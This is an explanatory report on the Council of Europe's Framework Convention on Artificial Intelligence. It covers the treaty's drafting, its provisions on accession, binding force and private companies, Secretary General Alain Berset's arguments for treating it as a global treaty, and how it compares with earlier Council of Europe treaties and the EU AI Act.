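# Alain Berset's case for the Council of Europe's AI convention as a global treaty

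## The Council of Europe, its Secretary General and the AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe may also join, and Alain Berset, the organisation's Secretary General, presents it as a global treaty. The convention has not yet entered into force. It needs five ratifications, and by early November 2026 it had two, from the European Union and from Bosnia and Herzegovina.

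### The Council of Europe and the European Union

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and is based in Strasbourg. Its member states have around 675 million inhabitants, according to Le News' *Former Swiss president to head Council of Europe* (2024). Its best-known work is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, under which people can take their own government to the European Court of Human Rights. Its members have since written many other treaties, and states outside Europe have joined some of them. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows that in October 2026 Kazakhstan acceded to the Convention on Cybercrime and Brazil signed a convention against the manipulation of sports competitions.

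People often confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union. Le News blames this partly on the flag, which the Council of Europe commissioned in 1955 and the EU later adopted. The name adds to the confusion because it resembles that of the Council of the European Union, an EU body in which ministers of the 27 EU states vote on EU laws. All 27 EU states belong to the Council of Europe, and no country has joined the EU without first joining the Council of Europe. The other 19 members include Norway, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

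For AI, the important difference between the EU and the Council of Europe is how they make law. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every EU state without needing approval from national parliaments. The Council of Europe cannot legislate in this way. Its members negotiate a treaty, and each government then decides whether to sign and ratify it. A member state that does neither has no duties under that treaty, even if its diplomats helped to write it. Switzerland, for example, has belonged to the Council of Europe since 1963 and has never joined the EU, as Swissinfo's *Berset* interview notes, so the European Convention on Human Rights binds the Swiss government while the AI Act does not.

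### What the Secretary General can do

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from the national parliaments, elects the Secretary General for five years. The Secretary General works with the organisation's other institutions, chiefly the Assembly, the Court and the Committee of Ministers, where the foreign ministers of the 46 member states take the political decisions. The Secretary General also represents the organisation and is responsible for its budget, which was almost 625 million euros in 2024, according to The Swiss Times' *Berset becomes the first Swiss Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2024).

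The convention gives the Secretary General a few further jobs, most of them clerical. Under the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024), states deposit their ratifications with the Secretary General, who notifies the others of each new signature and ratification. The Secretary General also convenes the Conference of the Parties, where the states bound by the convention will discuss how to apply it. This power has some weight because the Secretary General can call a meeting "whenever necessary", without waiting for a request. However, the Conference cannot meet until the convention is in force. The Secretary General cannot bind a state without its consent or propose amendments, which only the parties, their Conference and the Committee of Ministers can do.

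The Secretary General's remaining tool is persuasion. North Macedonia signed the convention on 8 May 2026, during a visit by Berset to Skopje, according to CADE's *North Macedonia signs Council of Europe AI convention* (2026). A week later the EU ratified it in Chișinău, at the yearly session of the Committee of Ministers, with Berset again present, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Governments like to time a signature to an occasion, so neither event proves that Berset changed anyone's mind. But they do show that the office is most effective when the Secretary General travels, asks governments to sign and gives them an occasion to do it.

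Berset sat in the Swiss government from 2012 to 2023 as head of the Department of Home Affairs, which made him health minister during the Covid-19 pandemic. He was also president of the Confederation in 2018 and 2023, an office that rotates each year among the seven ministers. In June 2024 the Assembly elected him Secretary General in the second round with 114 votes, against 85 for Indrek Saar of Estonia and 46 for Didier Reynders of Belgium, according to PACE's *Alain Berset elected Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2024). Swissinfo's *Ex-Swiss minister Berset takes up top post at Council of Europe* reported when he started that his supporters were counting on his "soft power" to strengthen the organisation's credibility.

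Berset took office on 18 September 2024, thirteen days after the convention had opened for signature in Vilnius. The text was final by then, and nine states and the EU had signed it. His predecessor, the Croatian politician Marija Pejčinović Burić, had called it a "first-of-its-kind, global treaty" in the Council of Europe's announcement on the day of its adoption. In Vilnius she described it more carefully as "an open treaty with a potentially global scope", as De La Feld (2024) reported for the news site Eunews in *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*. The second wording is easier to defend because it describes who may join without promising who will. She also hoped that ratifications would follow quickly. On the same day Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, celebrated the signing as the moment when the EU's AI Act went global. Berset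 inherited both her description and Pejčinović Burić's. They are hard to reconcile, since a government in Asia or Latin America may like the idea of a common treaty but not want to import an EU law.

### How the text came about

Work on the convention began in September 2019, when the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws on interviews, describes the steps that followed. A feasibility study of December 2020 recommended a new binding treaty rather than a non-binding text or an update of older treaties. A public consultation in 2021 found broad support for this, but respondents disagreed over whether to regulate private companies directly and how strong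 the monitoring should be. In 2022 a second body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over to negotiate the treaty. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat and vice-director of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, chaired it.

The negotiators came from the 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Israel, Australia and the Holy See. Only the member states could vote. Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States have observer status at the Council of Europe, which gives them standing access to its work, and the other six joined for this negotiation. The mix of non-member states was lopsided for a treaty meant to be global, since seven of the 11 are in the Americas, none is in Africa, and neither China nor India took part.

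The talks started slowly because the EU was still working on its AI Act and did not want a treaty that might conflict with it. Commission officials held the negotiation back until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023, according to Hoxtell, and ended in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

How European the treaty should be was disputed throughout. Schneider described the choice a month after the adoption, at the yearly European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG), which published its record as *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024). The negotiators could write a European convention that leaned heavily on the European Convention on Human Rights and its Court, or one that would also attract countries elsewhere. Schneider favoured the second, and critics in the media attacked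 him for being too inviting to non-Europeans. His reason was that most AI systems come from countries outside the EU, and many from outside Europe altogether, so a treaty among Europeans would miss the places where companies build the technology.

David Fairchild, who led the Canadian delegation, told the same meeting that he had seen his job as keeping the text usable for as many states as possible. He compared the convention to a rule that every country must have a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour or the length of its tail. Citing a British colleague, he added that the work was hard because treaty negotiators normally build on national laws, and in 2022 most countries had no AI law.

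Several governments said openly that they would accept a weaker treaty to bring in more countries. Hoxtell found that Germany, France, Spain and other EU states, along with the Commission, considered wide participation more important than an ambitious text that few would join. They could take this view because the AI Act would bind them in any case. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also pressed for flexibility, above all on private companies, and largely got it. Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that the treaty would shrink to a declaration of principles. These groups had little leverage, because although the Council of Europe counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry among those involved, governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. The wish for global reach therefore predates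 Berset's campaign, and it led negotiators to accept looser obligations in the hope that more countries would sign.

### What the convention asks of a party

A party is a state, or the EU, that has consented to be bound. Its duties cover the whole life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, wherever the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with some exemptions, such as for national defence. Each party must give effect to the principles of human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. It must also provide remedies. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, the people concerned should be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and should be able to complain to a competent authority. Parties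 must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, as appropriate for the context. A party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, repeat this process over the system's life, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. It must name at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Nearly all these duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose laws already meet them can keep those laws unchanged. The duties affect companies only through what their governments do.

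### From signature to entry into force

A government that wants to join first signs the convention, which announces its intention to join but does not yet bind it. It consents to be bound by ratifying, often much later and usually after its parliament has agreed. The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. A state that took no part in the negotiation can instead join by accession, without having signed first.

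Bosnia and Herzegovina is the first state to have both signed and ratified the convention. On 12 June 2025 its government authorised the minister for human rights and refugees to sign, as *BiH to join Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (FENA, 2025) reported. After the signing, the human rights ministry was to send the papers to the foreign ministry, which would start the ratification procedure (Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2025). The minister, Sevlid Hurtić, signed in Strasbourg on 9 December 2025, making his country the 18th signatory by the Council of Europe's (2025) count. The national news agency's headline was *BiH joins Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI* (FENA, 2025), which was premature, a common mistake in news about treaties. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the convention on 28 October 2026, the same day as two unrelated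 Council of Europe treaties. It still has no duties under the convention, because the convention is not yet in force for anyone.

The EU took longer, ratifying on 15 May 2026, some twenty months after it signed on the first day. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, and the Council of the European Union approved the conclusion of the treaty on 21 April in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe, since the EU is not a member.

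Three more ratifications are still needed, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states. Under the same EU decision, only the Union should become a party, because the subject falls within its exclusive powers, so the 27 EU governments do not ratify separately. Unless the EU changes its position, the missing member states have to come from the 19 outside it. Fifteen of those had signed by October 2026, according to the list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and one of the fifteen, Bosnia and Herzegovina, has now ratified. The November edition of *Recent Changes for Treaties* (Council of Europe, 2026), with entries up to 9 November, shows no further change. Had the remaining three ratified by 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

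Switzerland, the home country of both Berset and Schneider, is unlikely to ratify the convention quickly. It signed on 27 March 2025. According to Burkhalter's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, the justice ministry had until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for public consultation, and parliament can take up a bill only after that consultation.

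## What Berset argues in his speeches and articles

Berset has argued for the convention at the United Nations, in Paris, Strasbourg and Davos, and in an article for the American magazine *TIME*. These are prepared texts meant to win support. They are good evidence of his reasons and of which points he stresses to each audience, but not of whether he persuaded any government.

Berset (2026) makes his case most fully in *Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*. He spoke in Davos on 20 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum, to guests of digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes Switzerland's digital economy. There and elsewhere, he argues that no country can govern AI alone because it crosses borders, and that without common rules, governments will compete by lowering their standards. He also argues that a binding treaty can keep standards from falling in a way that voluntary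 promises cannot, and that the Council of Europe's convention is flexible enough for countries with very different legal systems to join.

### Why one country cannot govern AI alone

Berset began making this case within days of taking office, at the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting in New York in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Secretary General at the United Nations General Assembly* (2024), he said that national responses to digital problems were not enough, and that responses had to be multilateral and "must also have legal force" to be effective. He cited the new convention as the latest example and noted that countries around the world could sign it.

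Berset spoke at the EuroDIG meeting in Strasbourg on 12 May 2025. He recalled WannaCry, a ransomware attack that had struck exactly eight years earlier, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening* (2025). It infected computers in 150 countries, shut down hospitals and, by his figure, cost more than four billion euros. But WannaCry was ordinary malicious software, so it is a better argument for police cooperation than for a treaty on AI.

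In Davos, Berset mentioned AI-generated videos of Venezuelans celebrating events that never happened, fake images of children in Greenland waving American flags, and systems that digitally undress women and children. People can make such material in one country and spread it in another within minutes.

These cases give a government more reason to want rules in other countries than to join a treaty itself. A country that receives fake videos from abroad benefits when the country they come from joins the convention, but its own ratification does little to stop them. Every government therefore has some reason to let others go first.

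### The race to the bottom

Berset told his audience in Davos that a year earlier, people there had commonly said that Europe was leading the race to regulate AI, that the United States and China were leading the race to build it, and that the two could coexist. Since then, he said, a debate had begun about simplifying Europe's AI rules, and critics across Europe were warning that this could weaken them. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Berset also said that people who had helped shape Europe's rules were facing sanctions. He gave no names, but he probably meant the American visa bans of December 2025, whose targets included the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton.

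Berset said that "the real risk is a race to the bottom", in which governments treat safeguards as friction and compete by lowering standards. Similar reasoning appears in debates about tax and labour law. Each government fears that strict rules will drive companies to a more permissive country, so each relaxes its own, and all of them end up with weaker protection than they wanted. A common minimum standard can prevent this if the main competitors accept it and it is high enough to matter.

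Berset did not show that the convention meets either condition. The United States has signed it but not ratified it, and China took no part in the negotiations. He also did not name a country that had cut its AI safeguards to attract a company. His nearest example, the EU, is awkward because it was loosening its AI law even though that law was binding. A treaty is harder to change than a law because many governments must agree, which supports his case. But the convention's duties are so general that the EU could probably simplify the AI Act a good deal and still comply.

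Berset put the danger differently in *How to Govern AI in a World in Rupture*, published in *TIME* on 6 July 2026. He warned that a world unable to agree on rules would "hand AI to those who answer to no one", a line the Council of Europe later reprinted in a leaflet. His concern here is more the lack of accountability than competition between governments. This argument may suit countries outside Europe better. Most of them have no large AI industry to lose to a more permissive neighbour, but nearly all use foreign companies' systems, which their own courts and regulators can hardly reach.

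### "Binding, but flexible"

In Davos Berset called the convention "binding, but flexible". He has said more about its flexibility than about why it should be binding. He asserts that rules need legal force, but he has not examined companies' and governments' voluntary promises about AI to show where they failed. The Council of Europe also uses voluntary arrangements. In 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI, which it described as a response to rapid advances in the technology (Council of Europe, 2026). The agreement is consistent with Berset's remark in Davos that companies "cannot stand aside", since the convention does not bind them.

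He uses "flexibility" partly to mean that the treaty should last. At EuroDIG he described a dinner that President Macron gave for technology leaders at the Élysée Palace during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Someone asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, where AI would be in five years. Altman replied that he had no idea and that five years was an eternity, according to Digital Watch. Berset concluded that if the people building AI could not predict its future, nobody else could. The convention therefore does not try to foresee every use of AI, as he said in Davos, and in *TIME* he wrote that laws must also cover the AI still to come. This is a sensible reason for general rules, because a treaty that listed the systems of 2024 would already look dated.

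Berset also said in Davos that the convention could work across "different legal systems, cultures, and capacities". To help governments apply the treaty, the Council of Europe has developed HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks that an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He gave Switzerland as his example of a country turning shared principles into national practice. It prefers separate rules for each sector and, he said, was applying that approach in close collaboration with the network around ETH Zurich, the federal technical university.

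He concludes from this flexibility that the convention is "built not just for Europe". He used the phrase in Strasbourg in May 2025 and again in Davos eight months later, adding each time that the convention was for every country that believes AI must work for people. He was speaking mainly to Europeans both times, and in Davos the only country he asked to ratify the convention was Switzerland.

This flexibility makes the treaty less able to prevent a race to the bottom, because the more easily a country can join with its existing laws, the less the treaty does to raise its standards. The convention may still matter to a country that has no AI law and would have to create an oversight body or a way for people to complain. It would also make these harder to abolish later. So Berset's argument is strongest for countries with few rules, many of which are outside Europe. For the EU, the convention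 adds little to what the AI Act already requires.

### What he says to audiences outside Europe

On 11 February 2025 Berset opened a workshop on Africa's role in AI governance at the Council of Europe's Paris office, a side event of the AI summit. Canada and Japan had signed the convention there shortly before. The programme in *African engagement in global AI governance* (Council of Europe, 2025) lists ministers from Egypt and Madagascar, a Tanzanian member of parliament, a Moroccan official and two Japanese officials. One stated aim was to encourage African countries to accede to the convention. The organisers described it as a global instrument from the outset, offered to work with African countries "on a peer-to-peer basis", and spoke of closing the digital divide between rich and poor countries. Berset did not mention this divide in Davos a year later.

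On 23 September 2025, Berset addressed a more global audience at a reception at UN headquarters in New York during the General Assembly. The UN Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, hosted the reception, according to ITU's *Digital for Good* (2025). Berset began with 1950, the year Alan Turing asked whether machines can think and European governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights. He gave the AI convention a single sentence, calling it "the first treaty of its kind, open to the world". He did not say it was binding or mention a race to the bottom. His theme was balance. He said that technology that spreads lies can also detect them, and that the task was to combine protection with freedom and innovation with rights.

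The speech lasted only a few minutes, so what he left out may not mean much. He used his one sentence about the treaty to say that it was new and that anyone could join. His deputy made a similar point in Seoul on 2 December 2025, urging all states to sign and ratify the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary* (2025).

During the week in New York, Berset also discussed cybercrime and AI governance with President Daniel Chapo of Mozambique, and closer cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Organization of American States. The Council of Europe's *Secretary General Alain Berset concludes mission to UNGA80* sums up the trip with the line "European values brought to global debates". It also calls human rights, democracy and the rule of law shared responsibilities and "not regional concerns". A government in Africa or Asia could easily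 agree that these responsibilities are shared but be put off by the phrase "European values".

### Democratic security

Berset places AI within a wider idea that he calls democratic security. He explained it in *The Age of Democratic Security*, a speech to students at Columbia University in New York on 25 September 2025, two days after the UN reception. He said that real security means institutions that people can trust, laws that protect everyone equally, and enough stability for democracy to grow, and that armies alone cannot provide it. He named three threats: war, the erosion of democracy from within, and "systemic shocks", including climate change, AI and disinformation. He also warned against confusing democratic security with the "security of democracy", by which he meant governments restricting freedoms in the name of protecting them.

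Berset called democratic security a new doctrine, but the Council of Europe's leaders used the term at their first summit, in Vienna in 1993, when the Council was preparing to admit the former communist states. Berset has revived it at a time of war and rearmament. At Columbia he noted that the EU was ready to commit 800 billion euros to military defence, and he asked for the same urgency for democracy. Agence Europe's *Secretary General of Council of Europe defines democratic security* reported that he warned in a Vienna speech of a continent with "stronger militaries but weaker democracies". In late October 2026 he told Bernet and Spörri (2026), in *Berset wurde mit 3 kleinen Kindern Bundesrat*, that he feared democracy was not keeping pace with rearmament.

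When Berset talks about Europe's security, he presents AI as one of the dangers Europe must defend itself against, but when he talks to diplomats from around the world about technology, he presents it as something all countries can manage together through an open treaty. His choice seems to depend as much on the subject of the event as on where the listeners come from. He gave an American audience of students at Columbia the European doctrine without mentioning the AI convention. In Davos, he spoke to a largely European audience about the convention and never used the term "democratic security".

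The *TIME* article brought the two themes together for an international readership. Berset wrote that the rise of AI had become "a test of democratic security", which he described as security built on rights, institutions and law. The Council of Europe also used this passage in its leaflet. Linking the treaty to democratic security makes the case for it more urgent, but may also make that case less global. The doctrine of democratic security grew out of European worries about Russia, and Berset wants it to be part of a "New Democratic Pact for Europe". A government outside Europe might ask why it should join a treaty that is part of Europe's defence.

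The AI convention's full title includes the word "democracy", which Berset knows does not appeal to everyone. He told students at Columbia that after a meeting of world leaders in Kazakhstan, a head of state remarked that Berset had been the only one to speak about democracy. When Berset asked why, he was told that the word had "become woke".

### The precedents: cybercrime and data protection

Berset cites the Convention on Cybercrime as evidence that a treaty from Strasbourg can spread around the world. The convention requires its parties to criminalise acts such as hacking and computer fraud, and to help each other investigate them. In Davos, Berset said that the Council of Europe had adopted it "fifteen years ago". It opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001, more than 24 years before the speech. He had given the right year in Strasbourg in 2025, so this was probably a slip,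 but it makes the treaty seem to have spread faster than it did.

His predecessor, Pejčinović Burić, had already used the same precedent in a 2024 keynote, according to Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3*. She paired it with Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which requires its parties to protect personal data that computers process. The two treaties have fared quite differently outside Europe.

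| | Convention 108 | Convention on Cybercrime | AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1981 | 2001 | 2024 |
| Entered into force | 1985 | 2004 | Not yet |
| Parties | 55 | About 80 | None yet (two ratifications) |
| Parties outside Europe | 8 | More than 30 | None |
| First party outside Europe | Uruguay, 2013 | United States, 2006 | None |

The cybercrime treaty is a fair precedent in several ways. Non-European states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate both it and the AI convention. Both treaties have the same threshold for entry into force. The cybercrime treaty took two years and seven months to take effect, and the AI convention would take about as long if it entered into force in April 2027, so its slow start is not unusual. The cybercrime treaty also still attracts new members, such as Kazakhstan, which acceded in October 2026. Kazakhstan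 has an authoritarian government, so a state can evidently find the treaty useful without sharing Berset's support for democracy.

The comparison with the cybercrime treaty is weaker on the reasons for joining. Police investigating a fraud in Ghana or Peru often need data that a company stores in the United States. Under the cybercrime treaty, they can ask the American authorities to have the data preserved and then request a copy. Each party must keep a contact point open day and night for such requests. A country therefore benefits in practice as soon as it joins, and each new member makes the treaty more useful to the others. Parties to the AI convention agree to cooperate and exchange information, but they get nothing that a ministry or a police force needs every week. A new party gets a seat at the Conference of the Parties, some help with applying the rules, and perhaps a better reputation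 with investors and other governments.

Even with these advantages, the cybercrime treaty has not become universal. China, India and Russia have not joined. Russia pressed for a separate UN treaty on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024.

Convention 108 is probably the better guide to the AI convention's prospects. Like the AI convention, it sets standards for how a country treats people at home. Its 55 parties are the 46 member states, Russia, which joined while it was still a member, and eight countries outside Europe: Argentina, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay. Parties may not normally block the flow of personal data to one another on privacy grounds alone, and the European Commission takes membership into account when it decides whether companies may send Europeans' data freely to a country. Even with these modest benefits,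 it took 32 years for the first country outside Europe to join.

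## What the legal texts say about openness, binding force and the EU AI Act

The Council of Europe describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and Berset adds that it is open to the world. The treaty's text supports some of these claims better than others. Where the text is vague, the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report helps show what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

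The words "first" and "international" are accurate. Earlier international texts on AI, such as the OECD's 2019 principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, are voluntary. The EU AI Act is binding but is not a treaty.

The convention's scope is narrower than the term "AI treaty" suggests. It covers only AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights. A company training a new model is therefore largely outside the convention until it releases the model. According to the explanatory report, the model's design and development should then comply as well.

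### Who may sign and who must wait

Article 30 allows 58 governments and organisations to sign the convention without anyone's permission: the 46 member states, the 11 non-member states that helped to negotiate it, and the EU. Australia, which took part in the negotiation but has not signed, could do so at any time.

All other states come under Article 31. They cannot sign the convention, and can accede only after it has entered into force and the Committee of Ministers has invited them. This applies to 137 of the 193 members of the United Nations, including China, India and every country in Africa.

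Suppose that Brazil or Kenya decided today to join. A note by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office sets out the steps:

1. The country's foreign minister writes to the Secretary General to ask for an invitation. The Committee of Ministers could also act on its own initiative, but by custom the country asks first.
2. The Council of Europe's staff consult all 46 member states, including those that have not ratified the convention, and any parties from outside the organisation.
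3. A group of diplomats who handle legal cooperation examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers.
4. The Committee decides by a two-thirds majority, and every party to the convention must also agree.
5. The country has five years to use the invitation. It completes its own approval procedure, which usually involves parliament, and deposits its accession in Strasbourg.
6. The convention binds the country after a waiting period of three to four months, the same as for its entry into force.

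Brazil or Kenya could send the letter now but could not be invited yet, because the convention is not in force. If it entered into force on 1 April 2027, neither country could become a party before the second half of that year, even if everyone involved acted immediately.

So when Berset said in New York in 2024 that countries around the world could sign the convention, this was true only of the states that had negotiated it. Hoxtell calls the convention "universally open to accession", but it is more accurate to say that any state may ask to join, because accession requires an invitation, which any party can veto.

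The procedure need not keep many countries out. The Convention on Cybercrime also requires an invitation and the consent of all parties, yet it has spread well beyond Europe. The veto may be useful in a human rights treaty, since it allows the parties to refuse a government that uses AI for repression. The preamble refers to cooperation with states "that share the same values". But a country such as Kenya must ask a European organisation to let it join a treaty it did not help write, while UN treaties usually let any state join by its own decision.

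A non-European country that joins has most of the rights of a European one. It sits in the Conference of the Parties and can propose amendments. The Committee of Ministers, where it has no seat, decides whether to approve them, but no amendment takes effect until every party has accepted it. Parties that are not members of the Council of Europe must pay towards the Conference's work, and each agrees the amount with the Committee.

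### What "legally binding" means

Once the convention is in force, its parties must comply with it under international law. A few duties are quite firm, such as reporting to the Conference and giving an independent body the power to oversee compliance. Parties cannot choose which articles to accept, because the treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government lacks the power to legislate for their regions.

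Most of the other duties leave each government wide discretion. According to the explanatory report, the convention is not intended to create new human rights. A party's measures may include guidance, circulars and other "non-legally binding measures", so a government can meet some of its binding duties without adopting legally binding rules. Each party must also consider whether to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but it decides for itself which uses are incompatible.

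The convention has no court and no fines. Parties that disagree about its meaning must negotiate or find some other peaceful solution. They can take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, whose recommendations are not binding. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

Judges in Europe could give the convention more force. Hoxtell's interviewees expected national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, to use the convention's principles when applying existing human rights law to AI. Someone in Japan or Canada cannot take their government to that court. The treaty may therefore have more effect in Europe than elsewhere, which is awkward for a treaty meant to be global.

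### Companies, national security and defence

Under Article 3, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. If a ministry hires a company to sort welfare claims, the government must make sure the company's system meets the convention's requirements.

A bank that uses similar software to decide on loans is acting for itself. Here the government must "address risks and impacts", but it can choose how. It may apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. It must announce its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

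On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the Council of Europe convention showed three declarations on how parties would address private companies. Norway and the EU chose to apply the convention's obligations to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories could wait until they ratified to declare their choice. SWI swissinfo.ch's *How intelligent are safeguards against AI abuse?* reported that the convention "excludes private companies from its scope". This is an overstatement, because every party must do something about the risks that companies create, although the convention does not specify how much.

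The exemptions for security are broader. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, whether a government agency or a private contractor carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention covers ordinary police work, such as using facial recognition to find burglars, unless national security is at stake. It may not cover the same system when an intelligence service uses it. The convention excludes national defence entirely, including military drones, in wording that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

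### The dispute over a weakened text

The rules on companies were the hardest part of the negotiation. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a government opted out, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a government opted in. In January 2024 the talks stalled, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The final text is much closer to the American position.

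Critics thought this defeated the purpose of the treaty, because companies build and run most AI systems. Angela Müller, the head of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, warned in March 2024 that the treaty could give corporations "a free pass", SWI swissinfo.ch reported. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

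The negotiators replied that a stricter treaty would have stayed European and mainly bound countries that already had the AI Act or were likely to follow it. All the governments that had threatened to stay away did sign. But signing alone does not bind them, and Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify under President Trump. The negotiators may have weakened the text for a country that never joins, and the weaker text will apply to the countries that do.

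Critics probably overstate how much the compromise on companies weakened the treaty. The Commission's proposal would also have let a government exempt its companies, so a country could have avoided regulating them under either version. The Americans mainly gained the freedom to do this without openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. Civil society groups wanted a firm obligation to regulate companies, but neither option governments were debating included one.

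Hoxtell found that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments insisted on keeping security in national hands, as they had done in the AI Act, and the Americans gave way. The wish to keep the United States in therefore explains the weak rules on companies, but the EU bears much of the responsibility for the national security exemption.

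These concessions weakened the convention considerably, but parties must still apply it to their own ministries, police forces and courts, which make some of the decisions that affect people most. Civil society groups also succeeded in getting a duty to assess risks to human rights included. The rules on companies could become stricter without an amendment, because governments can change their declarations. The drafters wrote that they expected countries' approaches to develop. There is no similar mechanism for narrowing the exemptions for security and defence.

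### How the EU AI Act differs

The convention tells governments what they must achieve, and the AI Act tells companies and public bodies what they must do.

| | Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | States that ratify, and the EU | Companies and public bodies that develop, supply or use AI systems |
| Territorial reach | The territory of each party | The EU, including foreign companies that supply its market |
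| Duties on companies | None directly; each government chooses its approach | Bans on some practices and detailed rules for high-risk systems |
| Penalties | None | Fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Amendment | Approval by the Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every party | A vote of the European Parliament and the EU governments |

The AI Act reaches further in practice. It applies to companies anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). A Brazilian company that sells recruitment software in Germany must follow it, whether or not Brazil joins the convention. But the Act does not protect people in Brazil from the same software. Brazil needs its own rules for that, and joining the convention would oblige it to have them.

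The AI Act is also much easier to change. The pressure on Europe's rules that Berset described in Davos has since led to an amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months after the Commission proposed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Amending the convention would require every party's agreement, although the drafters expected any major changes to come through separate protocols.

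The new law mainly delays the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review (2026) reported. The rules for high-risk AI built into products will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The lawmakers said compliance had been harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also softened companies' duty to train their staff in AI.

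The EU tightened its rules in one respect. The new law bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also bans systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Berset had complained about this kind of system in Davos. The EU has postponed much of the AI Act, but because it also added these bans, the amendments are not simply the race to the bottom that he feared.

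### How the EU will apply the convention

The European Parliament consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote. When the EU ratified on 15 May, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act. The declaration covers companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, so it does not appear to cover what European companies sell elsewhere. Under the Council of the European Union's decision, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, so it does not plan any new legislation to comply.

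This plan has a timing problem. Eight days before the EU ratified the convention, its negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Agence Europe. If the convention entered into force in April 2027, the EU would have to comply for eight months before the act's rules on recruitment or credit applied. It could point to its data protection and discrimination laws in the meantime, and the convention is probably flexible enough to allow this. But the convention did not stop the EU from delaying the law it mainly relies on to comply.

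### European rules or shared principles

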